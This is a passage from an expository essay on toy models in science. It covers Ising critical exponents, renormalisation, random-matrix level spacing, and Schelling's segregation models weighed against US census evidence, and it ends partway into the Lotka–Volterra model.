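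The simplest estimate, *mean-field theory*, replaces each spin's neighbours with the average spin of the whole magnet, so M must satisfy M = tanh(M·Tc/T). For small x, tanh x ≈ x − x³/3, which gives M² ≈ 3(1 − T/Tc) near Tc and therefore β = 0.5 on any lattice. In Onsager's two-dimensional model, β is exactly 0.125. Mean-field theory also wrongly predicts a magnet in one dimension. *Critical Ising Model on the Periodic Cubic Lattice* (Yuan, 2026) notes that the theory puts Tc at 6J on a simple cubic lattice, about a third above the true value of 4.51J.

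Nobody has found a formula for β in three dimensions, but physicists can calculate it very precisely with a method called the conformal bootstrap. They assume that the critical state looks the same under magnification and has certain related symmetries. Then they rule out sets of exponents that contradict those assumptions until only a small "island" of possible values is left. According to *Conformal bootstrap*, a 2025 history of the method, it overtook computer simulation in 2014, when its results were three times as accurate as those of the best simulations.

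*Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024) reports the most precise calculation so far. It gives two other exponents, η = 0.036297612 and ν = 0.62997097, with uncertainties only in the last two digits. The standard relation β = ν(1 + η)/2 then gives β ≈ 0.3264187. *Bootstrapping 3D Conformal Field Theories with Product Analytic Functionals* (2026) still uses the 2024 results as the best available.

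*Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap* (Reehorst, 2026) explains why such bounds, which physicists often call rigorous, are not yet theorems. One reason is that the computer excludes only individual points, and the researcher infers that the space between them is excluded too. Reehorst closed this gap and three others, and proved bounds for every theory that meets a short list of conditions. These bounds put β between about 0.285 and 0.373, a wide range that still excludes both the mean-field and the two-dimensional values.

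The table compares these predictions with experiments. *Ising Universality in Three Dimensions* compiles the values for liquid mixtures and uranium phosphide, and *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* gives those for liquid and vapour. The estimate for chromium triiodide, a magnet that can be one layer thick, comes from *Resolution of the Two-Dimensional Ferromagnetic Spin-3/2 Ising Model via Cluster Growth* (2026) and is partly based on simulation.

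| Model or material | β |
|---|---|
| Mean-field theory | 0.5 |
| Ising model, two dimensions | 0.125 |
| Chromium triiodide, single layer | 0.13 to 0.15 |
| Ising model, three dimensions | 0.3264 |
| Liquid and vapour, two experiments | 0.324 ± 0.002 and 0.341 ± 0.002 |
| Perfluoroheptane and carbon tetrachloride | 0.324 ± 0.005 |
| Ethylene glycol monoisobutyl ether and water | 0.332 ± 0.002 |
| Uranium phosphide (U₃P₄), a magnet | 0.315 ± 0.015 |

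None of the bulk materials has an exponent near 0.5 or 0.125. Fluids also have more in common than one exponent. Physics Today (1977) shows that measurements on xenon, carbon dioxide, water and two kinds of helium fall on a single curve once each fluid's data are rescaled by two constants specific to that fluid.

The match is less close in the second decimal place. The compilation also includes mixtures with values of 0.289 and 0.368, and three values for one mixture, from 0.317 to 0.337, that differ by far more than their stated errors. In the 1970s the accepted value for liquid mixtures was about 0.34, but *Optical Studies of the coexistence curve of the n-heptane+nitrobenzene mixture* says later experiments support 0.325 to 0.327. *Long-range correlations in the statistical theory of critical fluid* (2019) cites many fluids with values of 0.34 to 0.36 and argues that they don't belong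 with the Ising model.

A less drastic explanation is that the power law is exact only in the limit as T approaches Tc, and needs corrections further away. Suppose t is the fractional distance below Tc and the true curve is t to the power 0.326, multiplied by (1 + √t). Someone who fits a plain power law between t = 0.0001 and t = 0.01 will get an exponent of about 0.345. Experimenters can't simply measure closer to Tc, because a fluid there is so compressible that its own weight makes it denser at the bottom. Some have sent fluids into orbit to avoid this problem. The high values are therefore weak evidence for a separate class of fluids, but the experiments also can't confirm the theoretical value beyond about two decimal places.

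### Averaging away the details

*Renormalisation*, which Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, explains why water and a grid of arrows share an exponent. It describes the same system repeatedly, in less and less detail.

We can divide a cubic lattice of spins into blocks three sites wide, each containing 27 spins, and replace each block with one new spin that points the way the majority points. We then shrink the picture threefold, so that the new spins are as far apart as the old ones were. Next, we work out what forces between the new spins would produce the patterns they show. These forces usually differ from the original ones. J may be larger or smaller, and there may be new forces between second neighbours or among groups of four. We then repeat the procedure with the new spins and forces.

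Each round makes the picture more random if the system is above Tc and more uniform if it is below. At exactly Tc, the forces settle into a pattern, called a *fixed point*, that another round leaves unchanged. Systems that start with different forces can reach the same fixed point, and those that do have the same exponents.

A chain is simple enough to work through by hand if we keep every second spin instead of taking a vote. At T = J/2 the correlation between neighbours is 0.96, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Each round squares it, giving 0.93, 0.86, 0.75, 0.56, 0.31, 0.10 and 0.01. Any starting value below 1 shrinks towards zero, so at every temperature above zero a chain looks random from far enough away, which matches Ising's negative result.

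In three dimensions, a small departure t from Tc grows about 5.7 times per round. A small magnetisation M grows about 1.77 times, because a majority vote enlarges any surplus. If M follows a power law, M ∝ t^β, then multiplying t by 5.7 must multiply M by 1.77. So β = ln 1.77/ln 5.7, or about 0.33, and the unrounded factors give 0.3264. This result does not depend on the strength of the original force.

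Other departures shrink. Even the slowest to shrink falls to about 40 per cent of its size in each round, so after ten rounds only about a ten-thousandth remains. Most details of the original forces, including the exact shape of the lattice, belong to this group. Yuan compares three cubic lattices that have the same exponents but different critical temperatures. On the face-centred lattice, where each spin has 12 neighbours instead of 6, the critical temperature is more than twice as high as on the simple one. A physicist who needs the critical temperature of a real magnet must therefore know that magnet's forces.

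Physicists rely on this account although much of it hasn't been proved mathematically. *Universal rotational invariance of two-point functions in cubic lattice models* (Qiu, November 2026) proves one part of it for three dimensions. A cubic lattice has preferred directions, so the correlation between two spins could fall off differently along an edge and along a diagonal, even when they are far apart. Qiu proved that this difference disappears at large distances in the Ising model and several related models, including at the critical point. The proof doesn't establish the exponents or show that every system in the class reaches the same fixed point.

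Three properties survive any number of rounds:

- **Dimension.** Blurring a flat sheet of spins never produces a solid block, and β is 0.125 for one and 0.326 for the other. From four dimensions upwards, mean-field exponents are correct.
- **Symmetry.** An Ising spin has two equivalent directions. If the spins can turn freely in three dimensions, β rises to about 0.37.
- **Range of interaction.** The results above are for forces that die away quickly with distance. If they fall off slowly enough, even a chain can be a magnet, as Freeman Dyson proved in 1969, and in three dimensions β can return to 0.5.

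A fluid and an Ising magnet are both three-dimensional, have short-range forces, and have a single quantity that can be above or below its critical value. The symmetry between liquid and vapour is only approximate, but the differences are among the details that stop mattering near the critical point.

### Random matrices and atomic nuclei

The random matrices that May used to model ecosystems came from nuclear physics. A heavy nucleus strongly absorbs slow neutrons at certain energies, called resonances, which mark the energy levels of the nucleus. The nucleus contains more than two hundred interacting particles, so nobody could calculate those levels one by one. In the 1950s Eugene Wigner instead asked how the gaps between levels would be distributed if the forces were random.

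In quantum mechanics, energy levels are the eigenvalues of a matrix. The smallest matrix with a gap has two rows and two columns, with a and c on the diagonal and b in both other places. Its eigenvalues are

(a + c)/2 ± ½√[(a − c)² + (2b)²],

so the gap between them is √[(a − c)² + (2b)²]. This is also the distance from the origin to a point with coordinates a − c and 2b.

Now draw a, b and c at random from normal distributions with mean zero, giving b half the variance of the other two. Both coordinates then have the same spread, and the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The probability of finding it at a distance g is proportional to the circumference of a circle of radius g, multiplied by a factor exp(−constant × g²) that makes large distances rare. If s is the gap divided by the average gap, this becomes

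p(s) = (π/2)s·exp(−πs²/4).

The formula has no free parameters. In it, p(s) is zero at s = 0, so levels are rarely very close together. Two levels coincide only if a − c and b are both zero, which is much less likely than either one being zero. The chance of a gap under a tenth of the average is 1 − exp(−π/400), or 0.8 per cent. If the levels were unrelated, p(s) would be exp(−s) and the chance would be 9.5 per cent.

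A nucleus is nothing like a matrix with four entries, but the size of the matrix hardly matters. For very large matrices, the exact curve starts with a slope of π²/6, about 1.64, while Wigner's starts with a slope of π/2, about 1.57. Mathematicians have since proved that, for large matrices, the distribution of the entries doesn't matter much either, but symmetry does matter. If a system's laws are different forwards and backwards in time, as they are for electrons in a magnetic field, the off-diagonal entries are complex numbers. Two levels then coincide only if three quantities vanish at once, so small gaps are even rarer.

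One nucleus yields too few clean levels for a good test. In *Fluctuation Properties of Nuclear Energy Levels* (1982), Rizwan Haq, Akhilesh Pandey and Oriol Bohigas pooled 1,407 resonances in 30 sequences from 27 nuclei, after dividing the gaps in each sequence by their average. Under Wigner's law, about 11 gaps should be smaller than a tenth of the average, compared with about 130 if the levels were unrelated. The data agreed closely with random-matrix theory, both in the gaps between neighbouring levels and in how evenly the levels were spaced over longer stretches.

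The pooling needed care because levels repel each other only if they have the same angular momentum and parity (whether the quantum state changes sign in a mirror). Mixing two unrelated sequences of equal density would raise the expected share of small gaps from 0.8 per cent to about 5 per cent, even if each sequence followed Wigner's law exactly.

### Explaining by showing what doesn't matter

The philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice think cases like these show how a caricature can explain something real. The main example in their paper *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014) is a toy fluid whose particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and scatter when they meet. Real molecules aren't confined to a grid, yet the toy fluid flows through a pipe like a real one, fastest in the middle and slower towards the walls.

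A common answer is that the toy fluid explains the real one because they share the features that matter: particles affect only their surroundings, collisions conserve momentum, and the grid has enough symmetry. Batterman and Rice object that a list of shared features doesn't explain why those features are needed, why such different fluids all have them, or why everything else is irrelevant. They think the explanation is a demonstration that everything else is irrelevant. Physicists can use renormalisation to demonstrate this, by starting from a huge range of possible systems and showing which of them end up at the same fixed point. This also produces the list of shared features as a by-product.

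Marc Lange objected in 2015 that this account makes explanation run in both directions. If the model explains the fluid because they belong to the same universality class, the fluid should explain the model equally well, and xenon should explain water. Lange also argued that belonging to a class is itself a shared feature, so the new account may be just another version of the shared-features account it was meant to replace. Finally, he denied that explaining something by a shared feature requires explaining why the feature is shared. We can explain why two balls fall at the same rate by pointing out that both are in a vacuum, without saying how the air was removed.

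Lange's point about direction is hard to answer if the model alone is supposed to be the explanation. It is much less of a problem if the explanation is the renormalisation argument and the Ising model is just the member of the class that is easiest to calculate with. But Batterman and Rice are right that a list of shared features is worth little without such an argument. Before renormalisation, nobody had a general reason to count dimension as essential and the shape of the lattice as irrelevant.

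They also apply their account to Ronald Fisher's model of why many species have about equal numbers of males and females. In the model, members of the rarer sex have more offspring on average, so parents gain by producing more of that sex until the numbers are even. The case is weaker here because, although Fisher's reasoning may well be correct, nobody has a procedure that starts with real animal populations and removes their details round by round.

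### Where universality stops

Even in physics, researchers have to establish which class a system belongs to. They long disputed the class of fluids full of charged particles, because electrical forces have a long range and some experiments gave mean-field exponents. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* reports a consensus that these fluids belong to the Ising class, although the Ising exponents sometimes hold only in an extremely narrow band of temperatures around the critical point.

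Many transitions have no critical exponents of this kind. Water in an open kettle jumps from liquid to vapour without the two becoming alike, and blurring the picture never leads to a critical fixed point. A small change to a model's rules can also remove the exponents. On a square lattice, β is 1/8 if each site has two possible states, up and down, 1/9 if it has three, and 1/12 if it has four. With five states, the magnetisation jumps to zero and the power law no longer applies.

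Some classes don't have a single value of β. *Universal Window for Two Dimensional Critical Exponents* (2008) discusses flat magnets whose spins turn in a plane but prefer four directions. Theory predicts that β varies continuously with the strength of that preference, so a detail of the material still affects the exponent. In the experiments the paper surveys, most of the values that fit no simpler class lie between 0.125 and 0.23, without the very large ones that the theory also allows.

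Wigner's law has limits too. The energies of a particle in a rectangular box come from two independent motions, one along each side, so the gaps between them usually look like those of unrelated levels. Hydrogen's levels follow Bohr's formula, and their gaps fit neither Wigner's curve nor the curve for unrelated levels. Random-matrix theory also predicts how the widths of nuclear resonances vary. In 2010 Paul Koehler and colleagues found that measurements of two platinum isotopes strongly contradicted this prediction, which shows that a theory can predict the gaps well and still get the widths wrong.

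Bouchaud considers universality one of the ideas from the study of phase transitions that apply far beyond physics, but it is harder to check there. A city has no obvious counterpart to the symmetry of a magnet, and its residents may influence each other over any distance. A power law in the data is not enough evidence, because many processes produce one without a critical point. Anyone looking for critical scaling in Schelling's model has to show that the exponents stay the same when the rules change, and then needs separate evidence that real cities belong to the same universality class.

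## What did Schelling's segregation model show, and how has it fared against evidence?

Schelling built his model to find out how much an observer can infer about people's preferences from the fact that two groups live apart. Hayes (2013) recounts in *American Scientist* that the first version was a line of plus signs and zeros that Schelling worked through with pencil and paper. Schelling gave a short account in *Models of Segregation* (1969) and a longer one in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971).

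### The checkerboard

The board is a square grid on which each square is a home. Residents belong to two groups, X and O, usually of equal size, and some homes are empty. A resident's neighbours are the occupants of the eight surrounding squares, and

like-neighbour share = neighbours of the same group / all neighbours.

A resident is content if this share is at least as large as a fixed threshold, or if they have no neighbours. The residents start in random positions. The computer then picks one at random and, if that resident is discontent, moves them to the nearest empty home where they would be content. It repeats this until everyone is content or no discontent resident can find such a home. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out these classic rules. Many later versions move the resident to a random empty home instead.

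A single row of 13 homes is enough to illustrate the model. Suppose each resident's neighbours are the occupants of the two nearest homes on each side, and the threshold is 30 per cent. A resident with four neighbours then needs at least two from their own group, while a resident with fewer neighbours needs only one.

```
Start         – X X O X X O – O X O X O
After move 1  – X X – X X O O O X O X O
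After move 2  – X X X X X O O O – O X O
After move 3  X X X X X X O O O – O – O
```

At the start, only the O in the fourth home is discontent, because it has four X neighbours. The empty home at the left end is closest but has only X neighbours, so this O moves to the eighth home. The X in the tenth home now has three O neighbours instead of two, so its share of X neighbours falls from a third to a quarter. That X moves into the O's old home. The X in the twelfth home has now lost its only X neighbour, so it moves to the left end, and everyone is content.

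Those three moves raise the average share of like neighbours from 42 to 86 per cent, although no resident wanted that much separation. Ten of the 11 residents were content with the original mixture, and all 11 would have been content if X and O had alternated along the row.

Something similar happens on a large board. With a threshold of 30 per cent and a tenth of the homes empty, about 17 per cent of residents are discontent in a random starting arrangement. In the version supplied with NetLogo, a free program for teaching simulation, the average share of like neighbours then climbs from about 50 to about 70 per cent. Rifaki (2026), in *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model*, calculates that each departure makes an average of 0.37 like neighbours discontent. One departure therefore leads to about 1.6 moves, including itself. Most departures lead to no others, and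 a few long chains account for most of the rearranging.

Schelling's model shows that people can live apart without being strongly prejudiced. Residents with a 30 per cent threshold don't mind being outnumbered two to one, yet they still end up mostly among their own group. This one counterexample is enough to show that segregation doesn't logically imply strong prejudice, and census data can't change that.

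The model doesn't show that mild preferences segregated Chicago or any other city. Schelling acknowledged this in the first lines of his 1971 paper, where he listed other sources of segregation: the practices of organisations, specialised channels of communication, and correlation with another variable (income, for example). He described the paper as an abstract study of one source, the interplay of individual choices.

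### How much depends on the rules

Boke and colleagues ran 54 versions of the checkerboard. They varied how far residents search, how many homes they inspect, whether they insist on a satisfactory home or accept any improvement, and whether two residents can share a square. In 14 versions, the board changed from mixed to segregated as the threshold rose, usually between 0.35 and 0.5. In another 20, it did the same but became mixed again at high thresholds. Ten versions never segregated, and the behaviour of the other ten depended on the search distance.

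Paradoxically, the city stays mixed at high thresholds, so the most intolerant residents live in the most integrated city. This happens because the model treats satisfaction as all or nothing. A resident who insists on 80 per cent like neighbours can't find such a home on a randomly mixed board, and so stays put. When Boke and colleagues let residents move to any home better than their present one, small clusters formed and grew, and high thresholds no longer kept the city mixed.

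The size of the neighbourhood matters more for Schelling's conclusion. The 54 versions used a radius of ten squares, which gives each resident about 157 neighbours on a half-full board. With Schelling's search rule, segregation then began only at a threshold near 0.5, compared with near 0.3 for eight neighbours. The difference comes from sampling variation. In a random arrangement, the like-neighbour share averages 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points for eight neighbours and 4 for 157. A share under 30 per cent is therefore common with eight neighbours but almost unheard of with 157, so nobody in the larger neighbourhood starts the chain of moves. Schelling's surprisingly low threshold applies to people who look only at the homes right next to theirs.

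Anastasi and Dalla Riva (2025), in *Schelling segregation dynamics in densely-connected social network graphs*, found even less overshoot when they replaced the board with a network. Each of their 1,000 agents began with 80 random contacts and, if dissatisfied, dropped contacts from the other group one at a time. Agents who wanted 50 per cent like contacts ended up with 52 per cent. When an X and an O break off contact, the share of like contacts rises for both, whereas moving house can lower the share of like neighbours for old and new neighbours.

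Segregation can emerge even when everyone prefers integration, which is a stronger result than Schelling's. In his model, a resident with a 30 per cent threshold is as happy in a completely segregated district as in a mixed one. Zhang (2004), in *Residential segregation in an all-integrationist world*, changed the rules so that everyone likes a half-black, half-white neighbourhood best, and found that segregation still emerged and persisted.

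Physicists have asked whether Schelling's model has a critical point like a magnet's. Earlier simulations on boards up to 60 squares wide had given exponents close to those of the two-dimensional Ising model. Rifaki ran more than 12,500 simulations on boards up to 320 squares wide and found no critical scaling. At the critical point of the two-dimensional Ising model, distant regions fluctuate together, so doubling the width of the board divides the variance between runs by only about 1.2. In Rifaki's simulations, doubling the width divided the variance by about 4, as expected if distant parts of the board varied independently. The switch to segregation happened at a threshold of about 0.275 on every size of board. A resident with two like neighbours out of eight has a share of 0.25, and one with two out of seven has a share of 0.286, so a small rise in the threshold in this range suddenly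 makes many residents discontent. These results undermine the comparison with magnets but don't affect Schelling's logical point.

People can also play the model as a game. In *Using Gamified Experiments to Tame Complexity*, Nicolás Olivé, Prignano and colleagues (2025) used a board of 400 squares, a fifth of them empty, and a threshold of one half. Teams of four could move any discontent counter to any empty square where it would be content, and tried to make every counter content with as little segregation as possible. The researchers also ran 10,000 ordinary simulations from each of the four starting positions. The simulations ended with average segregation of 0.86 to 0.89, where 1 is complete segregation, and all four teams finished clearly lower.

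The experiment used only four boards, and most of the players were researchers who knew the model. They were also acting as planners for the whole city, so we can learn little from their moves about how families choose homes. But the game does show that much of the segregation comes from each mover ignoring the effect on everyone else. A computer rule that always picked the move leaving the fewest counters discontent also produced less segregation, on average, than choosing among the permitted moves at random.

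### Tipping and crowding

Schelling's 1971 paper also contains a model without a board, usually called the bounded-neighbourhood model. It has a single district with fixed limits, and everyone in it reacts to the same overall mixture. Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, gives a compact version. Each white household has a minimum share of white neighbours that it will accept. Let w be the district's white share and F(w) the fraction of white households that would accept it. If white households have first refusal of every home and nonwhite households take the rest, then

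change in white share = F(w) − w.

Suppose the minimum white share that white households will accept follows a normal curve with a mean of 75 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 points. When the district is 80 per cent white, only 69 per cent of white households accept it, so the white share falls and more leave. At 90 per cent, about 93 per cent accept it, and the white share rises. The *tipping point* is 86 per cent. A district that starts above it ends up about 99 per cent white, and one that starts below it loses all its white residents, even though half of the white households would have stayed in a district that was a quarter nonwhite.

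Such a dramatic shift requires white households to have fairly similar preferences. In another of Easterly's examples, a third of them want at least 30 per cent white neighbours, a third want at least 60 and a third want at least 90. The district can then also settle at one third or two thirds white.

The two models make different predictions about geography. On the checkerboard, neighbourhoods overlap, so a change in one place affects the homes next to it and clusters can spread at their edges. In the bounded model, nothing outside the district matters, so two districts with the same mixture should behave alike, even if only one borders a large minority area.

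Bouchaud describes a third model under Schelling's name, with a single group of residents who care only about density. They prefer a moderately full neighbourhood to a crowded or deserted one. Suppose the ideal block has 50 residents, and two blocks have 45 and 52. Someone in the smaller block lives with 5 people too few. If they moved, the other block would have 53 residents, only 3 too many, so they move. The next person compares 6 too few with 4 too many and moves as well. Moving remains the better choice for each person left, until one block is empty and the other has 97 residents.

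An even split would have left everyone within two people of the ideal. Bouchaud uses this variant as a counterexample to Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that people who pursue their own interests also bring about the common good. He compares the outcome to a fluid separating into liquid and gas, an analogy that allows a rigorous proof. This version does not include race, so the evidence about race neither supports nor undermines it.

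### What people say they want

In 1991 the geographer William Clark compared Schelling's assumptions with surveys of the racial mixtures Americans preferred. According to Anastasi and Dalla Riva, he found that the real preferences did not match the assumptions but still generated segregation. Card, Mas and Rothstein, citing Clark among others in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (2008), report that white Americans preferred a minority share of around 10 per cent and strongly avoided neighbourhoods where it exceeded 25 per cent. Black respondents in surveys of that period tended to favour an even mixture, so a neighbourhood that suited a typical member of one group was unlikely to suit a typical member of the other.

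A wish for integration can add to segregation. The sociologist Mark Fossett called this the paradox of weak minority preferences. If a minority makes up a fifth of a city's population and all its members get their wish to live in half-and-half neighbourhoods, those neighbourhoods contain two fifths of the population. The other three fifths live in districts with no minority residents.

In 2006 the sociologists Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare objected to Schelling's use of a threshold. A resident who wants at least 30 per cent of neighbours to be from their own group is equally content with 31 per cent and 100 per cent, but leaves at 29. Survey answers they examined suggested that people respond more gradually to changes in the mix. In their simulations, gradual preferences produced much less segregation than thresholds did. If they were right, Schelling's result would depend on an unrealistic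 detail.

Arnout van de Rijt, David Siegel and Michael Macy disputed this in a 2009 comment in the *American Journal of Sociology*. They argued that gradual preferences can also segregate a city, and that the outcome depends on how much chance affects people's choices. Bruch and Mare replied in the same issue.

A small calculation shows why the strength of a gradual preference matters. Take two neighbourhoods and two groups of equal size. Let the odds that someone chooses the first neighbourhood over the second be exp(b × d), where d is the difference in their own group's share between the two, and b measures how much they care. If s is a group's share of the neighbourhood where it is more numerous, the mixture is steady when

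s = 1/(1 + exp[−b(2s − 1)]).

This is the mean-field equation for a magnet in different symbols. An even mixture always solves it, but that mixture is unstable when b is above 2. With b = 1, someone choosing between a neighbourhood made up entirely of their own group and one made up entirely of the other would pick the first 73 per cent of the time, and the city stays mixed. With b = 3, they would pick it 95 per cent of the time, and the groups separate until each makes up 93 per cent of its own neighbourhood.

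So segregation doesn't need a threshold, which supports the 2009 comment. But at the border, b = 2, people choose the all-like neighbourhood 88 per cent of the time, and few would call that a mild preference. So Bruch and Mare had a point about Schelling's more striking claim, that a weak preference is enough. How weak the preference can be depends on how people choose and how many neighbours they notice.

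### Looking for tipping points in the census

Card and colleagues searched for tipping in US census data from 1970 to 2000. They divided cities into census tracts, areas of about 4,000 people. The largest of their three ten-year samples had about 40,000 tracts in 114 metropolitan areas. For each tract, they compared the minority share at the start of a decade with the change in the white population over the next ten years, as a percentage of the tract's initial population. If neighbourhoods tip, this change should drop suddenly once the initial minority share passes a certain level.

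Because nobody knew a city's tipping point in advance, Card and colleagues used a random two thirds of the city's tracts to find the most likely point, then measured the drop there on the remaining third. Using the same tracts for both steps would have produced apparent drops even if the data were pure noise.

They found tipping points at minority shares of 5 to 20 per cent, averaging about 12 per cent in the 1970s and 14 per cent in the 1990s. Just beyond the tipping point, white population growth was lower by 12 percentage points in the 1970s, 14 in the 1980s and 7 in the 1990s. Tipping points were higher in cities where white residents expressed more tolerant attitudes, as the theory predicts. Rents and house prices showed little sign of a similar break.

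These are large effects, but a drop of 12 points in ten years is well short of the total exodus in Schelling's model. Card and colleagues count even a steep slope as tipping, because they argue that tract boundaries and differences within a city would blur a true jump.

Easterly used the same database and rejected the tipping model. He fitted a single smooth curve to the change in white share between 1970 and 2000 in about 41,000 tracts. The white share fell almost everywhere, whereas the model predicts that very white tracts stay white and tracts past the tipping point lose nearly all their white residents. According to his coefficients, a tract that was all white in 1970 lost about 16 percentage points over the 30 years, one that was 85 per cent white lost about 28, and one that was half white lost about 13. Mixed neighbourhoods were thus much more stable than the model implies. When Easterly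 let the curve move up or down for each of 202 metropolitan areas, it had a tipping point in just one, Johnson City in Tennessee.

The two studies' findings are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Easterly's curve was smooth, so it couldn't show a sudden drop. It also had the same shape for every city, so it would blur tipping points that vary from place to place. The curve falls furthest at around 85 per cent white, close to where Card and colleagues put the average tipping point. The nonwhite population of these areas nearly tripled while the white population grew by 15 per cent, so white shares had to fall somewhere whatever the mechanism.

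But Easterly is right that Schelling's story requires more than a sudden drop. A district that tips should also keep losing white residents until few remain, and many mixed districts did not.

Davis, Easton and Thies (2025), in *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change*, re-examined the same data to find where the changes had happened. They separated the suburbs from denser urban areas, divided the urban tracts by distance from the edge of a minority cluster (a group of adjoining tracts where minority residents outnumber white ones), and repeated the test in each zone. The table gives the estimated change in white population growth at the tipping point, in percentage points.

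| Zone | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tracts together | −12.1 | −13.6 | −7.3 |
| Urban, near a minority cluster | −6.8 | −2.3 | −5.4 |
| Urban, farther away | −1.8 | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| Suburban | −13.8 | −19.6 | −3.3 |

In the first two decades, the big drops at the tipping point were in the suburbs. These were mostly places that white people were moving into, and the newcomers favoured tracts with very few minority residents. The drops therefore reflect where white families chose to move, whereas in Schelling's model they result from white families leaving.

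Urban tracts far from any minority cluster are the cleanest test of the bounded model, because neighbouring tracts have little influence on them. The estimated drops there can't be distinguished from zero in the 1970s and 1980s, and are small in the 1990s. Near minority clusters the drops are real but, according to the paper's abstract, less than half as large as the earlier pooled estimates. In a 2024 draft, Davis and colleagues had gone further, calling the tipping effects "precisely-measured zeros" once they excluded fast-growing tracts. The table supports the later, more cautious wording.

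The checkerboard model fits the geographic evidence better than the bounded model. In the 1970s, the white share fell by at least 25 percentage points in 3,845 tracts. More than half of these lay at the boundary of a minority cluster, and about 80 per cent either lay there or were connected to it by an unbroken chain of tracts with similar changes. The racial mix also changes steeply but not abruptly across a boundary, as we would expect if people care about the next tract as well as their own.

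### Did mild preferences segregate real cities?

The checkerboard model predicts change at the edges of clusters, but other processes can produce it too. *Strong Spatial Spillovers Determine Neighborhood Shape and Neighborhood Change* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, applies similar reasoning to sorting by income and also finds that strong spillovers concentrate change at cluster boundaries. In the 1950s and 1960s, property speculators known as blockbusters worked along racial boundaries, frightening white owners into selling cheaply and reselling the houses to black families at a profit.

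Davis and colleagues accept that their evidence is not causal, but they doubt that income can explain most of the clustering, because the incomes of white and minority households overlapped a good deal. If people were sorting mainly by income, households of different races but similar incomes should have lived near each other more often than they did. This is a fair argument against income as the only cause, but it can't separate the effect of white households' preferences from that of discrimination by landlords, lenders or estate agents. Any of these could keep a black family out of a white district it could afford.

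There is more direct evidence that people react to their neighbours' race. In *Distinguishing Causes of Neighborhood Racial Change*, Bayer, Casey and colleagues compared homeowners whose new neighbour of a different race moved in next door with those whose new neighbour of a different race moved in slightly farther along the same block. Both groups experienced the same changes in schools, prices and crime, so those changes are unlikely to explain a difference in how often they moved. Both Black and white owners were more likely to move when the newcomer was next door. This supports Schelling's assumption that people respond to those closest to them, but it doesn't establish how much of a city's segregation that response accounts for.

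It's also doubtful that preferences were mild when American cities became segregated, even though Schelling showed that segregation doesn't require widespread hostility. Easterly cites surveys in which 73 per cent of white Americans said in 1966 that they would move if black people came into their neighbourhood "in great numbers", compared with 25 per cent in 1997.

Rules also kept American neighbourhoods segregated. Until 1948, courts enforced contracts that barred owners from selling homes to black buyers. From the 1930s, the Federal Housing Administration steered mortgage insurance away from black and mixed neighbourhoods. Discrimination by private sellers and landlords was legal in much of the country until the Fair Housing Act of 1968. Schelling's model leaves out such rules and lets any resident take any empty home. The statistician Cosma Shalizi calls the model extremely beautiful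 in his notebook entry *The Schelling Model* (2012), but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of racial segregation as Americans practised it.

Nobody has shown that mild preferences alone, the mechanism in Schelling's model, segregated any particular city. Segregation has since declined. Easterly puts the segregation of nonwhite Americans at 0.75 in 1970 and 0.53 in 2000, on a common index where 0 means an even spread and 1 means complete separation. But the law and white attitudes both changed in those years, so we can't tell from the fall which of them had mattered more.

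The model is more convincing as an explanation of why segregation can outlast its original causes. Suppose law and violence had divided a city, but the city then repealed every discriminatory rule and its residents became willing to accept up to 70 per cent unlike neighbours. In Schelling's model nobody would move, because everyone in the old clusters would already be content.

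## Can a model with false assumptions explain anything?

Suppose a doctor blames a patient's rash on a nut allergy, and a test then shows that the patient has no such allergy. The doctor's story may be clear and fit the rash perfectly, but it doesn't explain the rash. Most philosophers of science accept some version of the veridicality condition, the rule that whatever an explanation cites has to be true or nearly true, so a causal explanation has to cite real causes. Toy models seem to break this rule on purpose. Schelling, for example, knew that people in Chicago don't live on a checkerboard. Reutlinger and colleagues ask why anyone should take such models for more than "mathematized science fiction".

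Some philosophers answer by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. A *how-actually explanation* identifies what really produced something, while a *how-possibly explanation* identifies something that could have produced it. A detective who finds that a thin person can fit through the bathroom window has explained how a burglary was possible. To explain how it happened, the detective needs more evidence, such as a footprint on the sill.

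Reutlinger and colleagues argue that embedded toy models, which come from a well-confirmed theory, can explain how a phenomenon actually occurs. Autonomous toy models have no such theory behind them, and they think some of these, including Schelling's, explain only how a phenomenon could occur. Philosophers have three main ways of reconciling a false assumption with a true explanation, and they argue that none works for every autonomous model, though they don't rule out that some autonomous models can do better than Schelling's.

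### Removing the false assumption later

In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin defended idealisation as a temporary convenience. A scientist leaves something out to make the calculation possible, and can put it back later to check whether the result was nearly right. An astronomer can easily do this with the model of the Sun and one planet, by using Newton's theory to add Jupiter.

Reutlinger and colleagues think this defence cannot be used for autonomous models, because modellers have no theory from which to work out what to put back or how. The Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey is a good test of this claim.

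In the 1920s the zoologist Umberto D'Ancona showed the mathematician Vito Volterra catch figures from Adriatic fish markets. At Fiume, sharks and their relatives rose from about 12 per cent of the catch in 1914 to 36 per cent in 1918, after the First World War had curtailed fishing. By 1923 their share had fallen back to 11 per cent. Less fishing should help fish in general, so it was unclear why it had favoured the predators.

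Volterra wrote down two equations, which the American scientist Alfred Lotka had reached independently. With x prey and y predators,

rate of change of x = r·x − a·x·y

rate of change of y = b·x·y − m·y.

Here r is the rate at which prey multiply if nothing eats them, and m is the rate at which predators die if they have nothing to eat. The numbers a and b set how much each encounter reduces the prey population and increases the predator population. The assumptions are crude. Without predators the prey would multiply forever, a predator never gets full, and every predator is equally likely to meet every prey.

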